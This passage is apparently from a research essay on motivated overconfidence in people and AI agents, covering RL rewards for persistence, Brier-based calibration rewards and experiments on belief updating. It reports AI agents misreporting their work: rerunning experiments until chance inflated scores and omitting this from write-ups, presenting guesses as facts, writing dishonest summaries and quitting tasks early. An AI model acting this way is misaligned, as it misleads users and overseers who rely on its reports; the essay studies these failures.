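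Finally, the experimenters would need to repeat the whole experiment with a task that is easier than it looks, so that most people underestimate themselves and the truth is good news. Only five of the 176 people in Bonn were underconfident, too few to show how good news affects effort. If people work harder after learning that they are better than they thought, then effort fell in Bonn because the news was bad, not because people's beliefs became more accurate.

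## Whether training AI agents to persist inflates their estimates of success

Psychologists can change a person's confidence for an hour or so, whereas AI developers can shape an agent's behaviour over thousands of attempts. They do this mostly through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns reward more likely. On long tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, an agent that gives up usually earns nothing, so RL favours agents that keep going. It might also make them overestimate their chances of success.

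### How rewarding persistence could raise an estimate

An agent doesn't need a false belief to persist if there is no penalty for trying. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, however long it takes. Even if it has only a 2% chance of finishing, its expected reward is 0.02 if it continues and 0 if it stops. It could therefore learn never to stop while still estimating its chance at 2%. Similarly, the upper-confidence-bound rule tries unpromising options without overrating them.

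But agents already have habits when they start RL. Most of them run on language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people who think a plan won't work often say so and stop. An agent may therefore begin by stopping whenever its estimated chance of success falls below some threshold. Suppose its true chance is 30% and its threshold is 50%. If training rewards it for carrying on, it could earn the same reward by lowering its threshold to 20% and keeping its accurate estimate, or by keeping its threshold and raising its estimate to 60%.

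The second change could happen even if nobody rewards false forecasts. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and RL tends to reinforce everything an agent wrote in a successful attempt, including remarks about its chances of success. In the invented example that follows, an agent has a 30% chance of finishing each task if it carries on.

| What the agent writes | What it does | Average reward | Share of attempts before training | Share after training |
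|---|---|---|---|---|
| This will probably work | Carries on | 0.3 | 45% | 90% |
| This probably won't work, but it's worth trying | Carries on | 0.3 | 5% | 10% |
| This probably won't work | Stops | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Training removes the attempts in which the agent stops, because they earn nothing. Persisting earns the same reward whether the agent makes the hopeful remark or the honest one, so if training multiplies both kinds of attempt by the same factor, the hopeful remark stays nine times as common. The agent then makes a false forecast in 90% of its attempts, up from 45%. If honest persistence had been more common at the start, training would mostly have produced that instead. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that RL can lead models to reason towards the choice that training rewarded.

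Penalising attempts during training would solve only part of the problem, because it discourages a false forecast only when the forecast leads to a bad choice. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and has a 30% chance. With a penalty of 0.2, carrying on is still the right choice, so hopeful and honest attempts both earn 0.1 on average and training favours neither. With a penalty of 0.4, hopeful attempts lose 0.1 on average, so training discourages them.

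The two routes lead to the same behaviour in training, but they affect later users of the agent differently. When a user is deciding whether to pay for another day's work, an agent that reports a 30% chance of success but is willing to continue gives her useful information, while one that wrongly reports 60% would mislead her.

All of this is an inference from how RL works. No published study seems to have varied only the reward for persistence and measured whether agents' estimates of success rose. But researchers have tested whether agents act on their estimates and how different rewards affect the confidence they state.

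### Whether agents act on their estimates

Raising an agent's estimate of success will make it persist only if the estimate affects what it does. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering language models a series of nine contracts, each for a coding task. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it gained $1 for succeeding or lost $1 for failing, and then learned the result. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore break even on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

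Every model remained overconfident, and on average still estimated its chance of success at above 50% after repeated failures. But each model's choices were roughly rational given its estimates and its risk aversion. The models lost money on contracts mainly because they overestimated their chances.

Small changes in an estimate could also have large effects. Over the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only modestly, but it came to accept far fewer contracts, about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues attribute the large drop in Sonnet's acceptances to risk aversion, meaning that it accepted a contract only when it estimated a chance of success well above 50%.

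Suppose a cautious agent accepts only contracts for which it estimates its chance of success at above 65%, and its estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. It accepts three quarters of them. If its estimates all fall by 10 points, it accepts only one quarter. If training instead raised a cautious agent's estimates by 10 points, the agent could take on many more tasks that it was likely to fail. The second route is therefore possible without a large error.

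These results don't show that training caused the overconfidence, because Barkan and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after training. They also acknowledge that a model's stated estimate may differ from whatever guides its decisions. The stated estimates predicted the decisions well, but the same model produced both, so one might sometimes have been adjusted to fit the other.

Accepting a contract also differs from persisting once work has begun. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and allowed up to 70 actions on each, such as opening a file or running some code. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the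 estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and slowly on problems they went on to fail. Their ability to tell the two apart improved at first, then fell below its starting level. If an agent like this stopped only when its estimate of success was low, it would become less likely to abandon a hopeless problem the longer it worked on it.

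Barkan and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models estimated their chances of success no better than the other models did, and in some cases worse. We would expect this if RL inflated confidence, but reasoning models differ from the others in too many ways for the comparison to show that it does.

More recent agents also seem readier to act than to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, with one version in each pair calling for action and the other for restraint. The models acted correctly 80.6% of the time but held back correctly only 59.1%, and 16 of the 17 were better at acting. The best models got both versions right on just under 60% of the pairs. These figures measure only what the agents did, so they don't show whether an agent overrated its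 chances or knew the odds were poor and acted anyway.

### How rewards change stated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's stated confidence doesn't affect this reward. If its answer has a 30% chance of being right, it gets 0.3 on average whether its stated confidence is 30% or 80%. Declining to answer also gets 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher average reward.

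Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made confidence matter by subtracting the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. These are the average rewards when p is 30%.

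| What the model does | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and states 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Answers and states 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Answers and states 80% | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% | 0 | 0 |

Stating 80% instead of 30% lowers the model's reward by 0.25. In the invented example of the persistent agent, the same penalty would make hopeful attempts score lower than honest ones, where previously they were tied. A hopeful agent that stated 80% would receive less reward than if it stopped, and an agent that stated 30% and carried on would receive the most.

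The last row of the table shows why the reward for being right is needed. A model rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew were wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both rewards, an honest model earns p², which rises with its chance of being right, so it has a reason to give its best answer as well as to state its confidence truthfully.

Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score and similar rules that limit the penalty for a bad forecast. It can fail with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule with no such limit. Under that rule, a model that has a 30% chance of answering correctly and reports it honestly would earn −0.31 on average, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

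They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. They removed passages the model needed from some questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect and 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

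Ordinary RL raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was almost as high, at 62.1%, and the error was only 0.03. On six other sets of questions, ordinary RL left accuracy about the same but increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. With the Brier term, the error on these sets was 0.21, which is still large.

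Ordinary RL seems to have made the model more confident on both HotpotQA and the other questions. When a model is consistently overconfident, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, average confidence rose from about 93% before training to almost 100% afterwards on both sets of questions. Calibration still improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by much more than confidence, but it worsened on the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed.

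Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with three models they trained on maths problems. The table shows calibration error before RL, after ordinary RL, and after RL with Damani and colleagues' reward.

| Model and training questions | Error on the trained kind of question | Error on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
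| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 0.54 / 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 0.42 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 0.63 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.53 / 0.28 |

In all five cases, ordinary RL improved calibration on the kind of question the model trained on and worsened it on other kinds, though in one case by only 0.01. Developers who checked calibration only on the training tasks could therefore conclude that RL had made their model more trustworthy.

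The added term may reduce accuracy, however. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the Llama model's accuracy on maths problems was 59.5% after ordinary RL but 52.1% with Damani and colleagues' reward. The two Qwen models lost about two points or less. Damani and colleagues' proof shows which answers receive the highest average reward, but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to give them. The loss may occur because a model that honestly reports its chance of being right, p, receives an average reward of p². Raising that chance on a hard problem from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03 to the reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary RL. Lee and Lee recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy by also making the reward depend on the model's confidence in its reasoning.

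The ordinary RL models may have had better information than they reported. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths, its stated confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.47). A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached 0.65. Ordinary RL did not reward the model for reporting this information accurately. Prompting the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

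RL doesn't always increase confidence, though. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong both with and without RL. When the model used a search tool to answer HotpotQA questions, RL raised its average confidence from 91% to 97%. But when it wrote and ran code to solve competition maths problems, RL lowered its confidence from about 92% to 87%.

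Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported, whereas running code gives definite feedback. The search and coding agents also had different training, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. If Xuan and colleagues are right, though, training agents to persist should inflate their estimates less when their mistakes are obvious, as when a program crashes, than when they write a report that nobody will check for weeks.

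### Agents that take many steps

Most of these experiments asked how sure a model was of an answer it had just given, but an agent deciding whether to continue needs to forecast whether the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make that forecast in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of finishing the task. After each attempt, the training scored each forecast against the final result.

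Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, all based on the Brier score. As a control, another copy of the agent had the same training but earned its extra reward only for stating a number in the right format.

| | Before training | Control | Four versions of the calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
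| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

The calibration reward made the agent's forecasts much more accurate without any clear effect on how many tasks it completed. The control didn't improve, so the calibration reward must have been responsible.

Much of the improvement in calibration was easy to achieve, as Hathidara points out. The agent failed most tasks, and its failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error. The rise in AUROC shows that the trained agent also got better at distinguishing steps that led to success from those that didn't. Of the steps on which it was most confident early on, between 56% and 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

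The agent mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It didn't clearly improve at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Recognising which tasks it will fail would help an agent decide whether to start, but to decide whether to give up, it needs to know how the current attempt is going. In TextWorld, a different text-based game, training did improve the agent's ability to tell failing attempts from successful ones in the first few steps, and the agent completed 26% of tasks instead of 15%.

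In Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's slider experiment, people did less work once they knew their true success rate. The ALFWorld agent's average stated chance of success fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, yet it completed about as many tasks as before. This supports the view that an agent can keep working well without an inflated estimate.

But the agent in ALFWorld didn't have to use its estimate to decide whether to stop. It could state a 10% chance of success, keep going, and still earn reward for finishing, whereas the slider workers could leave. A closer comparison would let an agent quit, deduct reward for each step, and test whether it still attempted everything worth attempting after its estimates became accurate. Hathidara's experiment also can't show whether the agent's stated estimate was the one that guided its actions.

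It is hard to know how far these findings extend to the strongest current agents. Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than the models behind them, and it failed four fifths of its household tasks even after training. Hathidara trained each version of the ALFWorld agent only once. The tasks took dozens of actions, whereas current agents can work on a software project for the equivalent of a day or more. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a smaller improvement in AUROC on fewer test tasks. A larger model might more easily keep its estimate separate from its willingness to continue, but these experiments don't test that.

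### Overclaiming and giving up in current models

Evidence about stronger models comes mostly from the models' reports on their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing time each and asked them to invent a way of training language models. The aim was to match the gains from a recently published method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of those gains after an adjustment for how slowly it ran, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

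Both models nevertheless submitted write-ups that implied success. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

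This was overclaiming, but it probably wasn't false confidence. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised in their transcripts that the extra runs would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were intentionally cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. In any case, a model's optimistic report is weak evidence about the estimate it acts on.

Developers also describe such behaviour in system cards, the documents released with a new model that report how it behaved in tests. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2026. It covers 886 sessions of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5 and describes six recurring kinds of failure. For example, the model sometimes skipped nearly effortless checks and presented guesses as facts. A model might do this because it is too sure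 of its guess, or because it has learned that a finished-looking answer is good enough.

The same card also shows improvement. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 can handle much longer tasks than Sonnet 4.6, so greater persistence doesn't have to come with less honest reports. But this result may not carry over to other tests, since Fable 5 is one of the two models that exaggerated their results for Epoch AI.

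Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 may have become surer of its answers, or more willing to answer when unsure. It was also less honest under pressure, and more often agreed to say things it knew were false when it judged that they would do little harm.

Some of these models give up early, which would be rare if training had simply taught them to persist by overrating their chances. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to the model's system card. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, also advises on what to do when the model ends its turn before the work is done.

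An agent that stops early may still be overconfident, because it can overestimate the chance that its existing work is good enough as well as the chance that more work will succeed. Suppose an agent has written a program repair that has a 50% chance of being correct, and that an hour of testing would have a 50% chance of catching and fixing the problem if the repair is wrong. The hour would raise the agent's chance of success by 25 percentage points. If the agent wrongly thinks the repair is 90% likely to be correct, it expects the hour to add only 5 points and may stop.

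Rewarding an agent for continuing when it would otherwise stop too soon might even make its estimates of success more accurate, if it discovers mistakes during the extra work. Missed mistakes wouldn't explain why an agent quits before it has done anything. That agent could think the task is hopeless, or have learned that quitting earns the same reward as failing.

### Other reasons why agents overestimate their chances

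Much of the overconfidence seems to come from training that precedes RL. Before any RL, Damani and colleagues' model answered about 40% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but its confidence in its answers was about 93%. It had learned mainly by imitating text, and people usually publish solutions that they think work. Textbooks, for example, don't state the chance that each answer is wrong. A model that imitates such text may sound confident without estimating its own reliability, and RL can then preserve or strengthen that tendency.

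Inflated estimates could also come from the people or AI models that grade a model's answers during training. If they rate confident answers higher, the model will learn to sound confident whatever its chances of success. This would count as motivated miscalibration, because training rewarded the model for stating the wrong estimate, but it would have nothing to do with persistence. A model trained this way might state an 80% chance of success on every task and still give up at the first difficulty.

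Ignorance could also explain a large overestimate. Before training, when Hathidara had the ALFWorld agent give its most likely response, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. It completed only about 20% of tasks, so those forecasts were far too high. But 50% looks more like the answer of an agent with no idea of its chances than like optimism. On tasks that it usually completed, the same answer would have been too low. Moore and Healy's students similarly overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. The very overconfident agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied might also have had little idea how hard their tasks were.

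More capable agents can misjudge the standard their work has to meet, and so sincerely believe they have met it when they haven't. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and others, who gave AI agents six days to investigate the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and others attribute the failures partly to the agents' poor judgment of what was good enough to publish.

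Ignorance may also explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident on software problems they would fail. Each action gave them some sign of progress, such as a likely cause of the fault or a program that now ran, but they couldn't see the tests that would decide success. An unbiased agent could also grow more confident on problems it was going to fail, although over many problems it should learn to discount such signs.

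An agent could have several of these faults at once. A calibration reward penalises an inflated estimate whatever caused it, so we can't tell from the improvements achieved by Damani et al. and Hathidara whether the original errors came from imitation, reward or ignorance.

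## How to detect motivated overconfidence in people and AI agents

An estimate is motivated if it changes with what a person wants, or with what an agent's training rewards, while the evidence stays the same. A student who expects 70% in an exam and gets 40% may have been overconfident because she wanted a high mark, or because she didn't know how hard the exam would be. To find out which, a researcher would have to give her a stronger reason to want a high mark, without telling her anything new about her chances, and see whether her estimate rises.

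Detecting motivated overconfidence is difficult because most things that make people want a result also change what they know or how hard they try. If a researcher tells a student that her scholarship depends on an exam, she may study more, and then a higher estimate of her score could be correct.

### Paying people to be right

People sometimes make optimistic predictions they don't believe, perhaps out of loyalty. Paying them for accuracy should discourage this. Sports fans are good subjects for such a test because they know a lot about the teams but can't affect the result, so exaggerating their team's chances wouldn't help them perform better.

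Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game a few days beforehand. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team. The others, the neutrals, predicted a game involving neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. Some fans could win a $5 gift certificate for a correct prediction and others could win $50. Bookmakers' forecasts showed which team was more likely to win.

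Suppose the weaker team has a 35% chance of winning. A fan who picks it out of loyalty gives up $1.50 of expected winnings when the prize is $5, and $15 when it is $50. If fans were only professing optimism, far fewer should have picked their favourite team for the larger prize. But 81.0% picked it for $5 and 75.7% did so for $50, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Slightly more than half of these fans supported the stronger team, so many were right to pick it. Comparing fans with neutrals is a better guide to bias. Fans of the stronger team had about 4.5 times the neutrals' odds of picking that team, while fans of the weaker team had about a fifth of the neutrals' odds of picking it.

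Simmons and Massey also separately analyzed 313 people they called true believers. These people gave their chosen team a better than even chance of winning, expected to be surprised if it lost, and said they were extremely motivated to be accurate and genuinely believed their prediction. Optimism was somewhat weaker in this group but still strong. So a few fans were probably just being loyal, but many believed what they said.

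The payment tested whether fans were sincere, and the comparison with neutrals tested whether their wishes affected their beliefs. The evidence about wishes is weaker because nobody assigned fans to teams at random. A fan may be too optimistic because he trusts one-sided news, mostly from his team's players and local reporters, rather than because he wants his team to win.

If the fans' optimism had vanished when they were offered $50 for accuracy, the result would also have been hard to interpret. They might have been insincere all along, or they might have sincerely held a pleasant belief until it could cost them money, since Bénabou describes motivated beliefs as responsive to stakes. Paying for accuracy can also reduce ordinary errors, because people think harder about questions that pay more.

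### Whether good news counts for more than bad

Another kind of experiment tests whether people respond more strongly to new evidence when they like it. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective feedback about their intelligence and beauty. When the news was good, people revised their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. When it was bad, they paid less attention to how strong the evidence was and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral version of the experiment, the direction of the news made no difference.

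In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and colleagues (2022) found that people gave too much weight to positive feedback about their ability compared with negative feedback, and revised their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much smaller in a control experiment that had nothing to do with people's self-image.

These experiments need Bayes' rule as a benchmark because good and bad news should often change a belief by different amounts. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 70% chance of having scored in the top half on a test, and she receives a signal that is right two times in three. A good signal should raise her estimate by 12 points, to 82%, while a bad one should lower it by 16 points, to 54%. Someone who compared only the sizes of these changes might wrongly conclude that she was too sensitive to bad news.

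Ordinary reasoning mistakes can also look motivated. Suppose a man starts with 30% confidence but gives his earlier view too little weight, and reasons as if he had started at 40%.

| Signal | Correct new estimate | His new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 46% | 57% |
| Bad | 18% | 25% |

A person can seem to overreact to good news about his intelligence and underreact to bad news because he reasons as if his starting estimate had been higher than it was. He might make the same mistake about tomorrow's weather. If he had started at 70% and reasoned as if he had started at 60%, he would have seemed to underreact to good news and overreact to bad. Researchers who compare beliefs about intelligence with beliefs about a neutral subject can therefore find a difference merely because people's starting estimates differed between the two.

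*Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* (Drobner and Goerg, 2022) avoided this problem by keeping the topic the same. Its 419 participants took an IQ test with 15 puzzles and estimated their chance of being in the top half. Half then read an article saying that IQ strongly predicts income and health, and the other half read that IQ tests don't validly measure intelligence. Everyone received two signals about their result, each right two times in three, and estimated their chance again after each signal. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

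People who had read that the test mattered ended with estimates 4.8 points higher on average than people who had read an article dismissing IQ tests. This comes close to meeting the criterion for a motive, since both groups took the same test and received equally reliable signals. However, the articles may have given readers a little evidence about their scores. If IQ predicts success in life, a student who is doing well at university has some reason to think she scored well, and the article dismissing IQ tests weakens that reason.

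Drobner and Goerg also found that people who received more bad signals later rated the test as less important and said they had put less effort into it. Someone who does this can accept that she scored badly and still think she is clever. A study that measures only people's estimates would miss this way of protecting their self-image.

Other experiments cast doubt on how general the effect is. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, gave more than 1,500 people good and bad news about matters such as cancer survival and infant mortality, and found that they trusted both about equally. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found no bias toward good news about money. These results don't rule out a bias limited to beliefs about oneself, but the economist Alexander Coutts found no difference in how people updated beliefs about ability, money and neutral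 facts. They updated unevenly even on neutral facts, where they had no reason to prefer one answer over another.

By contrast, *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) reports a strong bias toward good news in an experiment with a control condition designed to isolate it. Psychologists have had a similar argument. Burton and others (2022) reported that people updated more when they learned that an event was less likely than they had expected. If that is true of neutral events, the usual method for measuring optimism would detect optimism where there was none. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) reports a failure to replicate the finding.

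Timing may account for some of the disagreement. In another experiment, Drobner found that people updated optimistically when they didn't expect to learn their true rank soon, but neutrally when they were about to learn it. People may benefit less from a pleasant belief that they will soon have to give up, or they may reason more carefully when they expect to learn the truth. An experimenter who promises to reveal the results at the end of the session may therefore remove the bias she is trying to detect.

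### What people remember a month later

Bénabou and Tirole's theory depends on people making bad news harder to recall, which they have little time to do in an experiment that ends within an hour. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, allowed a month. Students in Bonn solved ten puzzles of a kind often used to measure intelligence, then estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. Each then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group, so two students with the same rank could receive different news.

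He asked 178 of them for a new estimate in the same session and 109 others a month later. These are the average changes.

| | Same session | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| After good news (ranked above at least two of the three) | Up 10.8 points | Up 11.1 points |
| After bad news (ranked above one or none) | Down 14.2 points | Down 3.8 points |

Zimmermann found that in the session where people received news, they responded to bad news about as much as to good news, relative to how much they should have responded. A month later, bad news had lost about three quarters of its effect, while good news had kept all of it. People who had received no news didn't become more confident over the month, so time alone doesn't explain why confidence recovered after bad news.

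In a separate group of 119 students, Zimmermann tested memory directly, paying €2 for correctly recalling how many of the three comparisons had been favourable. About 91% of those who had received good news answered correctly, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. All but one had remembered the number 20 minutes after hearing it. A quarter of those with bad news said they didn't recall the number, although that answer earned nothing. Wrong answers after bad news tended to be too high.

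Some of this could happen without any wish to forget. A student who has forgotten her result may guess it from what she would expect of herself, and most of these students expected to be in the top half. Her guess would then usually be right if the news had been good and wrong if it had been bad. People may also remember good news better because they enjoy thinking about it and so do it more often.

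Zimmermann found that people recalled bad news better when he offered them considerably more money to do so, which means at least some of them still had the memory. Bad news also had a longer-lasting effect when he told people, right after the feedback, that he would pay them for an accurate estimate in a month. Both results fit the idea that people suppress bad news until accuracy becomes valuable. But extra money also makes people search their memories harder, and recall of good news was already too high to improve much.

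The experiment does not show why people would want to forget. They might do so because flattering beliefs are pleasant, help them impress others, or help them work. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the social motive by telling only some people that they would need to persuade an interviewer. To test whether people also do this to help themselves work, researchers could tell half the participants that they will face a long, tedious task that they might be tempted to give up on. If those participants then raised their estimates of their own ability without having learned anything new about it, they would seem to be using false confidence to motivate themselves.

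### Overconfident coding agents

For an AI agent, the criterion for motivated overconfidence can refer to what is rewarded. Researchers can observe this, so they don't have to decide whether the agent wants anything. The evidence that agents are overconfident is much better than the evidence about why they are.

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 coding tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of about 107 lines of code across four files. A separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished repair. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

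| Model | Tasks completed | Predicted before the work | Predicted after a normal review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Agreement between the models did not mean their predictions were accurate. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

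Looking for bugs lowered every model's average estimate of a repair's chance of success by 12 to 15 points. The models may have become better at spotting bad repairs, or they may only have lowered their estimates for all repairs. Lowering every estimate equally would improve calibration, since most repairs fail, but it would not improve discrimination between good and bad repairs.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed repairs. GPT's reviewer lowered them by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so looking for bugs added essentially no information. A simple statistical correction to GPT's normal estimates produced much better calibration. Gemini's reviewer lowered its estimates by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two reviewers seem to have found some real faults, but with so few successful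 repairs, the differences were not statistically significant.

The normal reviews don't establish that reviewers asked to confirm a repair were motivated to approve it, because they and the reviewers looking for bugs gathered different evidence. Reviewers looking for bugs took about 23 steps, compared with 13 in a normal review. In one case, a normal reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance, while the bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers could give both reviewers the same record of what an inspection had found and change only the instruction.

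Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work, as people tend to, by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's repairs on 25 tasks. Both reviewers preferred GPT's repairs. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT had in fact completed more of the full set of tasks. A model that mainly favoured its own work would not rate a rival's so highly, so difficulty in recognising faulty code, whoever wrote it, explains the results better.

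Estimates made partway through the work don't fit a simple account of motive either. If inflated estimates kept agents going, they should have stayed high while work remained. But Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was nearly useless as a warning of failure. The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they worked, so whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the model or on how researchers ask. Kaddour and colleagues also used separate agents to do the work and to judge it, so the falling estimates may not have guided the work.

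The experiment dates from February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, which may judge themselves differently. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a research survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports conflicting findings on whether language models can assess themselves well.

### Changing the reward and keeping the tasks

A direct test for motive would be to give an agent the same tasks twice, rewarding attempts in only one version. A hypothetical agent might complete 35% of its tasks in both versions.

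| | Attempting rewarded | Attempting not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 70% | 55% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 35% |
| Overestimate | 35 points | 20 points |

Fifteen points of the overestimate depend on the reward and may be motivated miscalibration. The other 20 points are general overconfidence, which might come from imitation, ignorance, or a habit that earlier rewards created and that the agent now shows whatever the current reward is. This test can detect only bias that still responds to incentives, so it would miss such a habit.

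Even the 15 points could reflect a real rise in the agent's success rate, because it might try harder when attempts earn a reward. Researchers therefore have to measure its success rate in both versions. With 100 attempts in each, they could miss a real change of about 13 points, nearly the whole effect. With 1,000 in each, the uncertainty would fall to about 4 points.

The agent might also treat the reward as evidence. A user who rewards attempts has probably chosen tasks that the agent can do, so a higher estimate would be reasonable. The researchers could remove this clue by telling the agent that a coin toss had decided the reward. Encouraging words about attempting might also, by themselves, lead a language model to write higher numbers. A third version could test for this by rewarding declining in equally warm language. If the agent's estimate then fell below 55%, the reward would be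 a better explanation than the tone.

An unclear request can also confuse the results. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) notes that an agent may report low confidence because the next action is hard or because the user hasn't said what they want. If the instructions about rewards happened to make the goal clearer, confidence would rise for a good reason. Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in the action separately from how incomplete the request seemed, which made them better at recognising when to ask a question. The same separation would show which of the two ratings had changed with the reward.

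Researchers could also adapt the experiments on good and bad news. They might give an agent reports from a checking program that is right two times in three, and see whether rewarding attempts makes the agent respond more to passes than to failures. If an agent keeps notes during a long project, they could check whether it drops failed tests from the notes more often than successful ones. Some omissions would be harmless, since an agent has little reason to keep notes on a bug it has fixed.

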